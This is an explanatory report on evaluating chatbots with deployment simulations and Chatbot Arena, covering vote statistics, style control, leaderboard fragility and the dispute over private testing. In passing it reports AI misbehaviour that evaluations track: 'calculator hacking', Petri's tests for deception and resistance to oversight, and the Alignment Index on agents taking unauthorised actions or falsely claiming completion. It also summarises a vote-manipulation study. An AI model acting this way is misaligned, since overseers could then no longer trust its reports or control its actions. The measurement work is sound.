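Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure takes still more data, because a single case could go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any failure that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, this also gave a detection limit of roughly 0.003%, a rate at which they would expect 20 cases. The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this is only one example, and the problem was fairly common.

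WildChat's templated prompts make the limit worse than the formula implies, because thousands of nearly identical requests reveal few new failures.

Some failures that matter occur at rates far below any of these limits. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. At 18 billion messages a week, a failure that happened once in ten million messages would occur about 1,800 times. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for this in the calculation, but the correction can't help with uses that never appear in the log. Developers still need tests designed to provoke specific failures in those uses.

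### OpenAI's role as judge of its own models

OpenAI supplied the real rates in the WildChat test, and one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading. Outsiders can download WildChat, but they can't check OpenAI's private data. The study also used OpenAI's software to generate the answers. Researchers using the API may not be able to reproduce ChatGPT's hidden instructions, tools and safety filters, so their errors could easily be larger than 2.44-fold.

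Because the rates are so low, even rare mistakes by the judge could distort them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would add 10 cases per 100,000, more than twice GPT-5.4's measured rate of extremism. It would also make the same kind of mistake on both sets of conversations, which could make WildChat and ChatGPT seem more alike than they are. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the WildChat test measures only how well the judge's labels on one set of conversations predict its labels on the other.

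Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag answers as misaligned, without showing it which model wrote each answer. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Petri is designed to look for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, so the close agreement may mean both methods mostly measure general quality.

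They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may favour them too. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so their prompts may also predict those models' behaviour better than Claude's or Gemini's. Anthropic and Google could test this by running the same comparison on their own logs.

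## Chatbot Arena: rankings from volunteers' votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the prompts and vote on the answers, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. In the deployment simulations, by contrast, OpenAI supplied the conversations and an OpenAI model graded the answers. The team that released LMSYS-Chat-1M launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. By May 2025 it had over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025).

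### One vote, from prompt to ranking

Suppose a visitor asks for a packing list for a week's hiking in Norway. The site picks two models, but some are likelier to come up than others. Under the 2025 policy, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, the ten highest-rated models had a weight of 3, and most others had 1. LMArena showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. (Companies can also test unreleased models on the site, which has led to a separate dispute.)

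The visitor reads the two answers without seeing the models' names and can keep chatting with both models before voting. Four buttons let the visitor choose the first answer, the second answer, a tie or "both are bad".

The vote then has to pass several filters. One uses a language model to find messages that try to make a chatbot identify itself, such as "What is your name?". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that under 4% of votes involve such messages. Another filter keeps only a limited number of votes on the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The vote on the hiking question would almost certainly be kept, but many votes on "hi" would probably be removed.

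Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a method of this kind that compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test included 25 people who had typed gibberish or repeated themselves endlessly, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 14 people, 13 correctly, but missed the other 12 anomalous users. Such a test may also have trouble telling careless voting from sincere but unusual taste.

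The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry fit. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, while a tie or a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. How far a vote moves a model's rating depends on how surprising it is:

pull of one vote = actual result − expected result

A win over an equally rated model has a pull of 0.5 on a model's rating. A loss to a model it should beat 90% of the time has a pull of −0.9, almost twice as strong. If a model has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a single win adds only about 0.1 points to its rating. The 95% margin of error on that rating is about 12 points either way, even if we know the opponents' ratings exactly.

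Arena accounts for this uncertainty when it assigns ranks. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. In July 2025 Arena changed how it weights votes, to stop frequently shown models from counting too heavily. This widened the intervals and produced more ties.

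A single score per model also cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for such cycles in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, so a single score loses little information about these votes as a whole.

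### What is known about the voters

Arena's public records contain very little information about who the voters are, though they show a lot about how people vote. By January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The site received one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes when it added models or updated the leaderboard. Some voters therefore come because of AI news, and the mix of people may change from week to week.

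A few visitors account for many of the votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Arena's public log up to August 2024, which has 1.8 million battles. In the 1.26 million votes they analysed most closely, the most active 1% of voters cast 22%. These roughly 4,000 voters averaged 69 votes each, while the rest averaged 2.5. The study counts each hashed IP address as one voter, so some of the most active may be several people sharing an address.

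The log records the time, the language and some features of each prompt, but not the voter's age, country, occupation or reason for visiting. In November 2025 Arena added leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine. These group votes by the field of the prompt, so a student's vote on a legal question counts towards the legal leaderboard just as a lawyer's would.

Chiang and colleagues expected mainly hobbyists and researchers to use the site, an expectation also stated in LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMArena's policy, however, states a belief that an open site will attract people who "accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users", but offers no survey of voters to support this. The spikes in traffic fit an audience of hobbyists and researchers better, but only a survey could establish who the voters are.

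### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. A model can therefore climb the ranking by writing more, without becoming more accurate. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the site's correction, called style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit. If a and b are the ratings of models A and B:

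ln(odds that A wins) = (a − b) × (ln 10)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms describe how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each starts as a relative difference:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a length term of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, because readers notice 20 extra tokens much more in a short answer. The fit then rescales each term by its standard deviation and estimates the γ coefficients together with the ratings. It can separate the effect of length from the models' ratings because the same model writes answers of different lengths in different battles. If a model's longer answers win more often, the fit attributes the extra wins to the length term.

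*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Chatbot Arena's 2024 coefficients beside its own. In the experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the chatbots on a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. The agents then had three days to improve their chatbots using the votes before a second round of voting.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
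|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With Arena's length coefficient, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of 43 rating points. If the two models are equal, this raises the answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The other three features are worth 3 to 5 points each. RSI Arena had far fewer votes, so its estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the effect of style depends on the models and the people comparing them.

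Style control changed the order of the 2024 leaderboard. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Style control has been the default view since May 2025.

The correction assumes, often wrongly, that length affects votes without making an answer better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that an answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and more useful, and the fit cannot separate the effects of the two on votes. They call for experiments that vary length at random.

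The style correction also assumes that style has the same effect on every kind of request. Arena found that the effect was different when models searched the web, and in August 2025 it made the uncorrected scores the default on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. Even within one leaderboard, the coefficients might need to be different for a joke and a tax question.

The four features leave out other aspects of style, such as tone. Arena had a Gemini model label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them. Adding tone and emojis to the correction lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

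A rating corrected for style therefore does not predict which answer people will choose. In RSI Arena's second round, the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained scored 1,061 after style control, about the same as NVIDIA's version at 1,054. But when the two met in an extra round of 65 battles, people chose NVIDIA's answer 39 times and the other chatbot's 18 times. A company choosing a chatbot for customers may care more about the raw preference, while a researcher comparing the models' knowledge may prefer the corrected rating.

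### New filters and new kinds of vote

Arena's data have changed even when the leaderboard looked the same. In August 2025, Google's image model, nicknamed "nano-banana", attracted many people who wanted to generate pictures. Some typed their requests into the vision arena, where models could read images but not produce them, so votes on those requests could only compare two failed responses. Arena began filtering such requests out of the vision arena on September 2 and out of the text arena on September 8.

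Arena later revised its prompt categories. In October 2025 it removed prompts from the coding category that only looked like code, and it applied the change to past data as well. In November it added a category of "Expert" prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need. These make up 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for the "Hard" category. A model that leads on Expert prompts may be a good choice for a research laboratory, but its results on the other 94.5% are a better guide to how it would do with Arena's visitors as a whole.

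In January 2026 a new data pipeline began applying the filters more consistently to all votes and extended the limit on repeated prompts to the image and video arenas. Arena reported that the rankings barely changed, though scores based on few votes could shift more. This is good evidence that the earlier inconsistencies had done little harm to the main leaderboards.

LMArena promised in 2025 to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, but only a portion of the prompts and answers. The votes and names are enough for outsiders to recalculate the ratings, but without the full text they cannot check whether the filters removed the right conversations.

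The largest change to the votes came on May 12, 2026, when Arena began counting votes from visitors who had come to chat with a single model. Many visitors use the site this way, and since March it had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena planned to add the votes from March to May over the following month. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. They may be closer to everyday work than prompts from people who came to compare models, though Arena has not tested this.

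In the new votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit, much as it does for length. The left-side bias mostly adds noise if the site places models on the left and right at random. The same-company bias could favour companies whose models people often choose for single-model chats. It may arise because a model continues a conversation more smoothly when a closely related model began it.

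The new votes may also exaggerate the gaps between models. Visitors in these battles can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it counts is a win or a loss. In Chen and colleagues' main sample of ordinary battles, about 36% of votes were ties or "both are bad", which pull two models' ratings together. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, ordinary battles would put it about 75 points ahead, and converted battles 120 points ahead. Mixing the two kinds should not change the order of this pair, but it makes ratings from before and after the change harder to compare, and the two new terms do not correct for this.

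### From votes to behaviour

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on longer tasks that they carry out with tools. The rankings are based on signs of success or trouble, such as whether people download the files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. In October Arena added the Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to measure how often agents take unauthorised actions, credit the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished.

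These measures avoid asking people to judge work they may not have time to check, but their definitions can be wrong too. The first "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. In October it replaced its score for recovering from command-line errors, which had left out sessions without errors, and began using an LLM judge to decide what counts as a failure. Many models changed position as a result.

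### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. They ran the same test on other comparisons of models and on sports results.

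| Data | Who or what decided | Results removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | The matches | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually strong effect on the fitted scores, and GPT-5.1, used as a judge, classified both votes as atypical.

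MT-Bench has 80 carefully written questions and judgements from several sources, including expert annotators. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts make its ranking steadier. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench's ranking was also much steadier than Chatbot Arena's when an LLM did the judging. MT-Bench compares only six models, whereas Chatbot Arena's data cover 64, including several versions of some models. When two models are almost equal, a few results can decide which ranks first, however carefully people vote. The basketball results show the same fragility, even though the winner of a game doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

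The test also looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, whereas losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a different search on the same 57,477 votes and had to remove five to change the leader. They then set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than their margins of error. Across several datasets, this took an average of 13 times as many changes. A few odd votes are therefore unlikely to mislead a reader who treats models with overlapping intervals as tied, but a company that advertises a narrow first place is relying on very little evidence.

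Voters could also manipulate the rankings deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena without bot protection or other defences. About a thousand dishonest votes were enough to move a chosen model up or down. The study does not show that anyone has done this on the real site.

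The researchers worked with Arena's developers on countermeasures. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed, and a check for malicious users, and the developers were adding reCAPTCHA and logins. By May 2025 LMArena was running reCAPTCHA on every chat and vote, capping the number of votes per internet address per day, and delaying leaderboard updates so that staff could deal with problems first. Logins were to be optional. According to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the defences make an attack substantially more expensive. An attack is still possible, and stricter logins might drive away some of the casual visitors whose votes Arena wants.

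### Voters have become harder to please

Even honest votes can mean different things at different times. Chen and colleagues examined votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that companies promise not to alter. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the years directly. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

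The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder prompts alone cannot explain the increase. New voters alone cannot explain it either, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters who returned over at least a month. People who joined later were also harsher in their first vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that people got used to better AI and came to expect more. The log contains no prompt text, so they could not compare votes on identical questions, and they cannot tell whether people demanded more or became better at spotting mistakes.

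Among decisive votes, those that chose one answer over the other, however, the stronger model's share did not change during 2024. This supports the ranking, which depends mainly on which model beats which. The gaps between scores can still change, because Arena counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, its lead falls from 77 points to 68 without any change in either model.

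The raw share of "both are bad" votes is also a poor measure of progress. Across all battles, it rose slightly from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model's rating increased by 245 points.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the comparison as a reference. They estimated each month's shift in standards from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This method requires Arena to keep old models running, but its 2025 policy allowed it to retire models once newer versions or better and cheaper rivals appeared. Nobody has yet shown whether voters' standards kept rising at the same pace after August 2024.

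### Fresh prompts, hurried readers

Arena's main advantages are that developers cannot train on its questions in advance and that voters cannot favour a model for its famous name. Its scale also allows for varied prompts. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total.

Votes can also reveal problems that fixed tests miss. In RSI Arena's first round, the chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth out of ten in the human ratings. Its long hidden reasoning helped on AIME, but sometimes reached the length limit, so users got a hurried final answer.

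Critics of Arena say that voters reward answers that look good over answers that are right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In RSI Arena's first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of those longer answers were surely better. But in the second round, the agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lengthened its chatbot's typical answer from 61 tokens to 508 and cut its gap to NVIDIA's version from 207 points to 35, even after style control. The chatbot may have become more helpful, or style control may not have removed all of the advantage of longer answers.

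RSI Arena's checks suggest that some people vote without reading. Huang, Wang and colleagues accepted a vote only if the person had had enough time to read both answers, and discarded all votes from browsers that usually failed this test. They also removed the organisers' votes and other noisy votes. In the first round, these filters removed 23% of votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. In battles where one answer was deliberately off-topic, voters chose correctly 100 times out of 102. But an off-topic answer is easy to spot at a glance, so this check cannot show whether people notice a wrong date or a faulty calculation.

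Chiang and colleagues tested that more directly by having graduate students judge random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

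These errors made the better model look less dominant:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Win rate, Arena voters | Win rate, first expert | Win rate, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Voters and experts picked the same winner overall, so the votes were good enough to rank models this far apart. The leading models are much closer together, and an error that most voters overlook could decide which of two ranks higher. Xing's analysis shows that more votes would not solve this, because people who can't see a difference between two answers will split about evenly, just as they would if the answers were equally good.

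## The dispute over private testing and unequal data access at Chatbot Arena

When the leading models are only a few points apart, a company's rank on Chatbot Arena can depend on how many models it enters and how often the site shows them. In April 2025, thirteen researchers, eight of them at the AI company Cohere or its research arm, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They argued that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model, publish only the best score, and collect far more of Arena's data than their rivals. LMArena, as the site was then called, disputed much of this but later changed some of its rules.

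### How the researchers found the hidden models

The study grew out of Cohere's experience with Chatbot Arena. In October 2024 the company entered Aya Expanse, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), in the Arena, and its researchers noticed that the model appeared less often than commercial models. When they asked the organisers why in November, they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of unreleased models.

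The researchers could not tell from Arena's public data who was doing this, because LMArena removes battles with private models before releasing the data. So they combined several sources, which together cover about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers.

| Source | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Battles that LMArena published or gave to Cohere | about 2 million | Changes in the languages of prompts |
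| Old copies of the public leaderboard | 14,300 records | Each provider's share of battles, and retired models |
| Battles that the team collected with a script | 5,864 | Private models and sampling rates |
| One-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 | Repeated prompts |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on 2 million battles, but its evidence on private testing comes from 5,864 that a script collected from January to March 2025. The script opened the site about 150 times a day, asked both models "Who are you?" and voted for a tie. Arena discards such votes, so the script should not have affected the ranking. Based on the answers, the paper attributes 64 private models to ten providers, including 27 to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Another 14 models gave answers that did not identify their provider.

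A model can be wrong about its maker, as when some of LMArena's own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT and the researchers recognised them only by their code names. For 20 of Meta's 27 models, the script recorded at least eight answers that pointed to Meta. For the other seven, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, it recorded between one and four. Even without those seven, Meta would have had twice as many models as Google. The study dates all 27 to March, although its own records show two of them in battles in February.

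The true numbers may well be higher. The team found 16 more Meta models on the separate leaderboard for models that read images, and a script that records 150 battles a day can miss a model. The team found six private models from Cohere, while LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists nine over a slightly longer period. LMArena does not dispute the figure of 27 for Meta in that response. Private testing was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 300 pre-release tests in the site's first two years.

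The two sides disagree about who could test models privately. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that LMArena had told only some providers about the option. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that providers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

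### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model, and each gets about 1,900 votes. The standard error of each rating is then 8 points. Some versions will score too high by luck and others too low, and the company publishes the highest score. On average, that score will be too high by:

apparent gain = c × standard error

Here c is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

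| Versions tested (N) | c | Apparent gain | Gain left after 2,000 more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 points | 6.0 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18.0 points | 8.7 points |

The last column assumes that Arena adds votes cast after the release to those from the private test. The gain from early luck then shrinks only as new votes accumulate, and with 27 versions it would fall below one point after about 28,000 of them. If Arena instead calculated the rating from new votes alone, the expected gain would disappear immediately, because luck in the first sample has no effect on the second. The new rating would still have a margin of error, but it would be as likely to be too low as too high. Either remedy works only if the company can't withdraw the model after a disappointing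 new rating.

However, versions of a model usually differ in quality. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 43 points above the average version's rating. About 37 of those points would be a real difference that would remain after more votes, and only six would be luck.

Much of the dispute is about whether those 37 points are an unfair advantage. The researchers say they are, because a rival that tests only one version can't pick the best of several. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, argues that helping companies select their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Testing many versions makes the comparison unfair for someone who wants to know which company has the better methods, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a chatbot, provided that person's tastes resemble those of Arena's visitors.

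LMArena was right that the study's first estimate, a gain of about 100 points, was weak evidence about Arena. The researchers had drawn ratings at random from a bell curve, and the width they chose for it determined the result. LMArena simulated identical versions using real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14. In a revised version of the study, the researchers simulated individual battles and reported a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions of differing quality, although a summary box still has the old figure. For 50 identical versions they now give 17.7 points, using an approximation that slightly overestimates the gain. The two sides' estimates of how much luck can add are therefore close. How much companies gain from real differences between versions remains unknown, because scores from private testing are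 not public.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company could still test identical copies and publish only the higher score.

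### Llama 4 Maverick

New votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one people can use. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. The version Meta had entered was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one it had released.

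Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model it submitted was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and added the released version to the site.

Meta tested its 27 private models in the weeks before this release. The researchers could not see those models' scores, so they could not tell how much of Maverick's second-place ranking came from choosing among versions and how much came from training it to be pleasant to talk to.

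### Unequal shares of the battles

The researchers used the number of battles listed for each model on old leaderboards to estimate how much of Arena's data each provider had received. They put OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received an estimated 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, which have more permissive licences, received 8.9%.

These are shares of model answers, and each battle has two answers, so OpenAI's models could have seen up to 41% of the prompts if they were never paired with each other. The total number of battles is also uncertain. The researchers assumed 3 million because Arena had about 3 million votes, but many visitors leave without voting, and LMArena says it has served tens of millions of pairings.

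The remaining 119 or so models were proprietary (available only through their makers' services) and received 61.4% of the data. On average, each received about 1.4 times as much as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as a fully open-source one. These per-model gaps are smaller than the gaps between company totals, because large companies also enter more models. LMArena objected that the study put open models at 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from how the models are labeled, since the study's two groups of open models, open-weight and fully open-source, together received 38.6%.

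The researchers also measured how often the site showed each model. On January 31, a private Google model appeared in 52 of the script's 152 battles, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same rate on February 28, while the highest rate for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. With so few battles a day, the 34% figures have margins of error of eight or nine points. Using each provider's highest rate for any model on any day also gives companies with many models more chances of a high figure, but chance can't explain a tenfold gap.

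This is partly because LMArena gave extra weight to new and top-ranked models. GPT-4.5 reached 34% the day after its release. LMArena says it favours the best models, whoever makes them. But new models did not always get extra weight. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B, dated March 2025 in its full name, appeared in only five of 151 battles on March 19.

### Retired models

LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired in its code. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had an average of ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025, and they describe all 205 as "silently deprecated". But their percentages add up only if the 205 include 38 models already on the official list, in which case about 167 were retired without an announcement. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones, a much smaller gap than the one in sampling rates.

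A retired model's rating still depends on its old battles, even though visitors' requests change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian may have left before Russian prompts became common. The researchers simulated this problem with four models and two kinds of task, and the ranking changed when one model left halfway through. But they chose extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

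### What Arena's data are worth

A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt Arena sends the model. Developers whose models ran on other companies' servers had to rely on public data or ask LMArena for 20% of the battles involving their models. A company also receives more prompts when it enters more models. When Cohere went from one private version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

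The prompts that developers receive from Chatbot Arena partly predict later ones. Removing duplicates from the prompts Cohere received eliminated about 20% of them on average, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer can also learn from the prompts that don't repeat which topics and styles of request are common on the site.

To estimate the advantage of Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

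| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the study reports as a 112% gain. The last copy scored about 204 rating points higher than the first, and three quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of Arena data.

LMArena fairly objects that the result does not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an LLM judge. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's for ordinary models, but they may not for a model trained on Arena data, which could learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than visitors do. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help a model answer Arena-like prompts. The researchers would have had to enter all three copies in the Arena and wait for votes to find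 out how many places a company could gain on the leaderboard.

The researchers conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to Arena. MMLU can't fully support this, because its questions are multiple-choice, and a chatbot can become much better at writing letters or explaining code without gaining factual knowledge. It would be more useful to test the three copies on requests from other people, such as WildChat's users, or to have recruited participants compare them. If the advantage disappeared there, the copies would have learned mainly what Arena's visitors ask and like. The researchers also trained only one copy on each mix, so the small differences in MMLU scores could be due to chance.

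### Interests on both sides

Cohere competes with the companies it criticised and could gain from some of the changes it requested. For example, it would get more data if Arena showed open-weight models more often. The researchers disclosed that some of them had entered models on Arena and that their experiments included private versions of Cohere's models. The five researchers from outside Cohere worked at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on the leaderboard. The Logic notes that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that Arena doesn't show whether a model suits businesses, which are Cohere's target customers.

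LMArena was defending its own work, and it needs AI companies to supply models. Early access to unreleased models also attracts visitors. Arena now sells evaluations that use the same community voting as the public leaderboard, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. These sales give Arena a reason to please the companies it ranks, but also a reason to treat them equally, since its scores would be worth little to customers if people thought companies could buy better ones.

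These interests don't show which side is right. In response to each other's criticism, Singh, Nan and colleagues corrected their simulation and LMArena changed its rules. The researchers kept their main findings when they presented the study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### Which rules have changed

In a policy dated May 27, 2025, LMArena (2025) stated that all providers may test several versions. It also said that if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, it would mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A company could avoid the label by testing ten, although chance alone could still raise its best score by about 12 points. From June 15, LMArena also kept a public list of retired models.

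On September 18, 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag with broader coverage. It applies to any model that was tested anonymously before its release, however many versions the company tried, and stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Arena no longer gives a required number of votes, and the policy doesn't specify whether votes from the private test still count once the tag is removed. Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, without explaining why.

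Arena's policy as it stood in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A company that offers a model on Arena before its full release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

The researchers made five main requests in 2025. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of October 2026.

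| Request | Arena's rule in October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Only the company receives the results, and it may withdraw a model | Not met |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit | Not met |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for reasons such as age, price or availability | Not met |
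| Show a pair of models more often when the result is uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions | Partly met |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Met |

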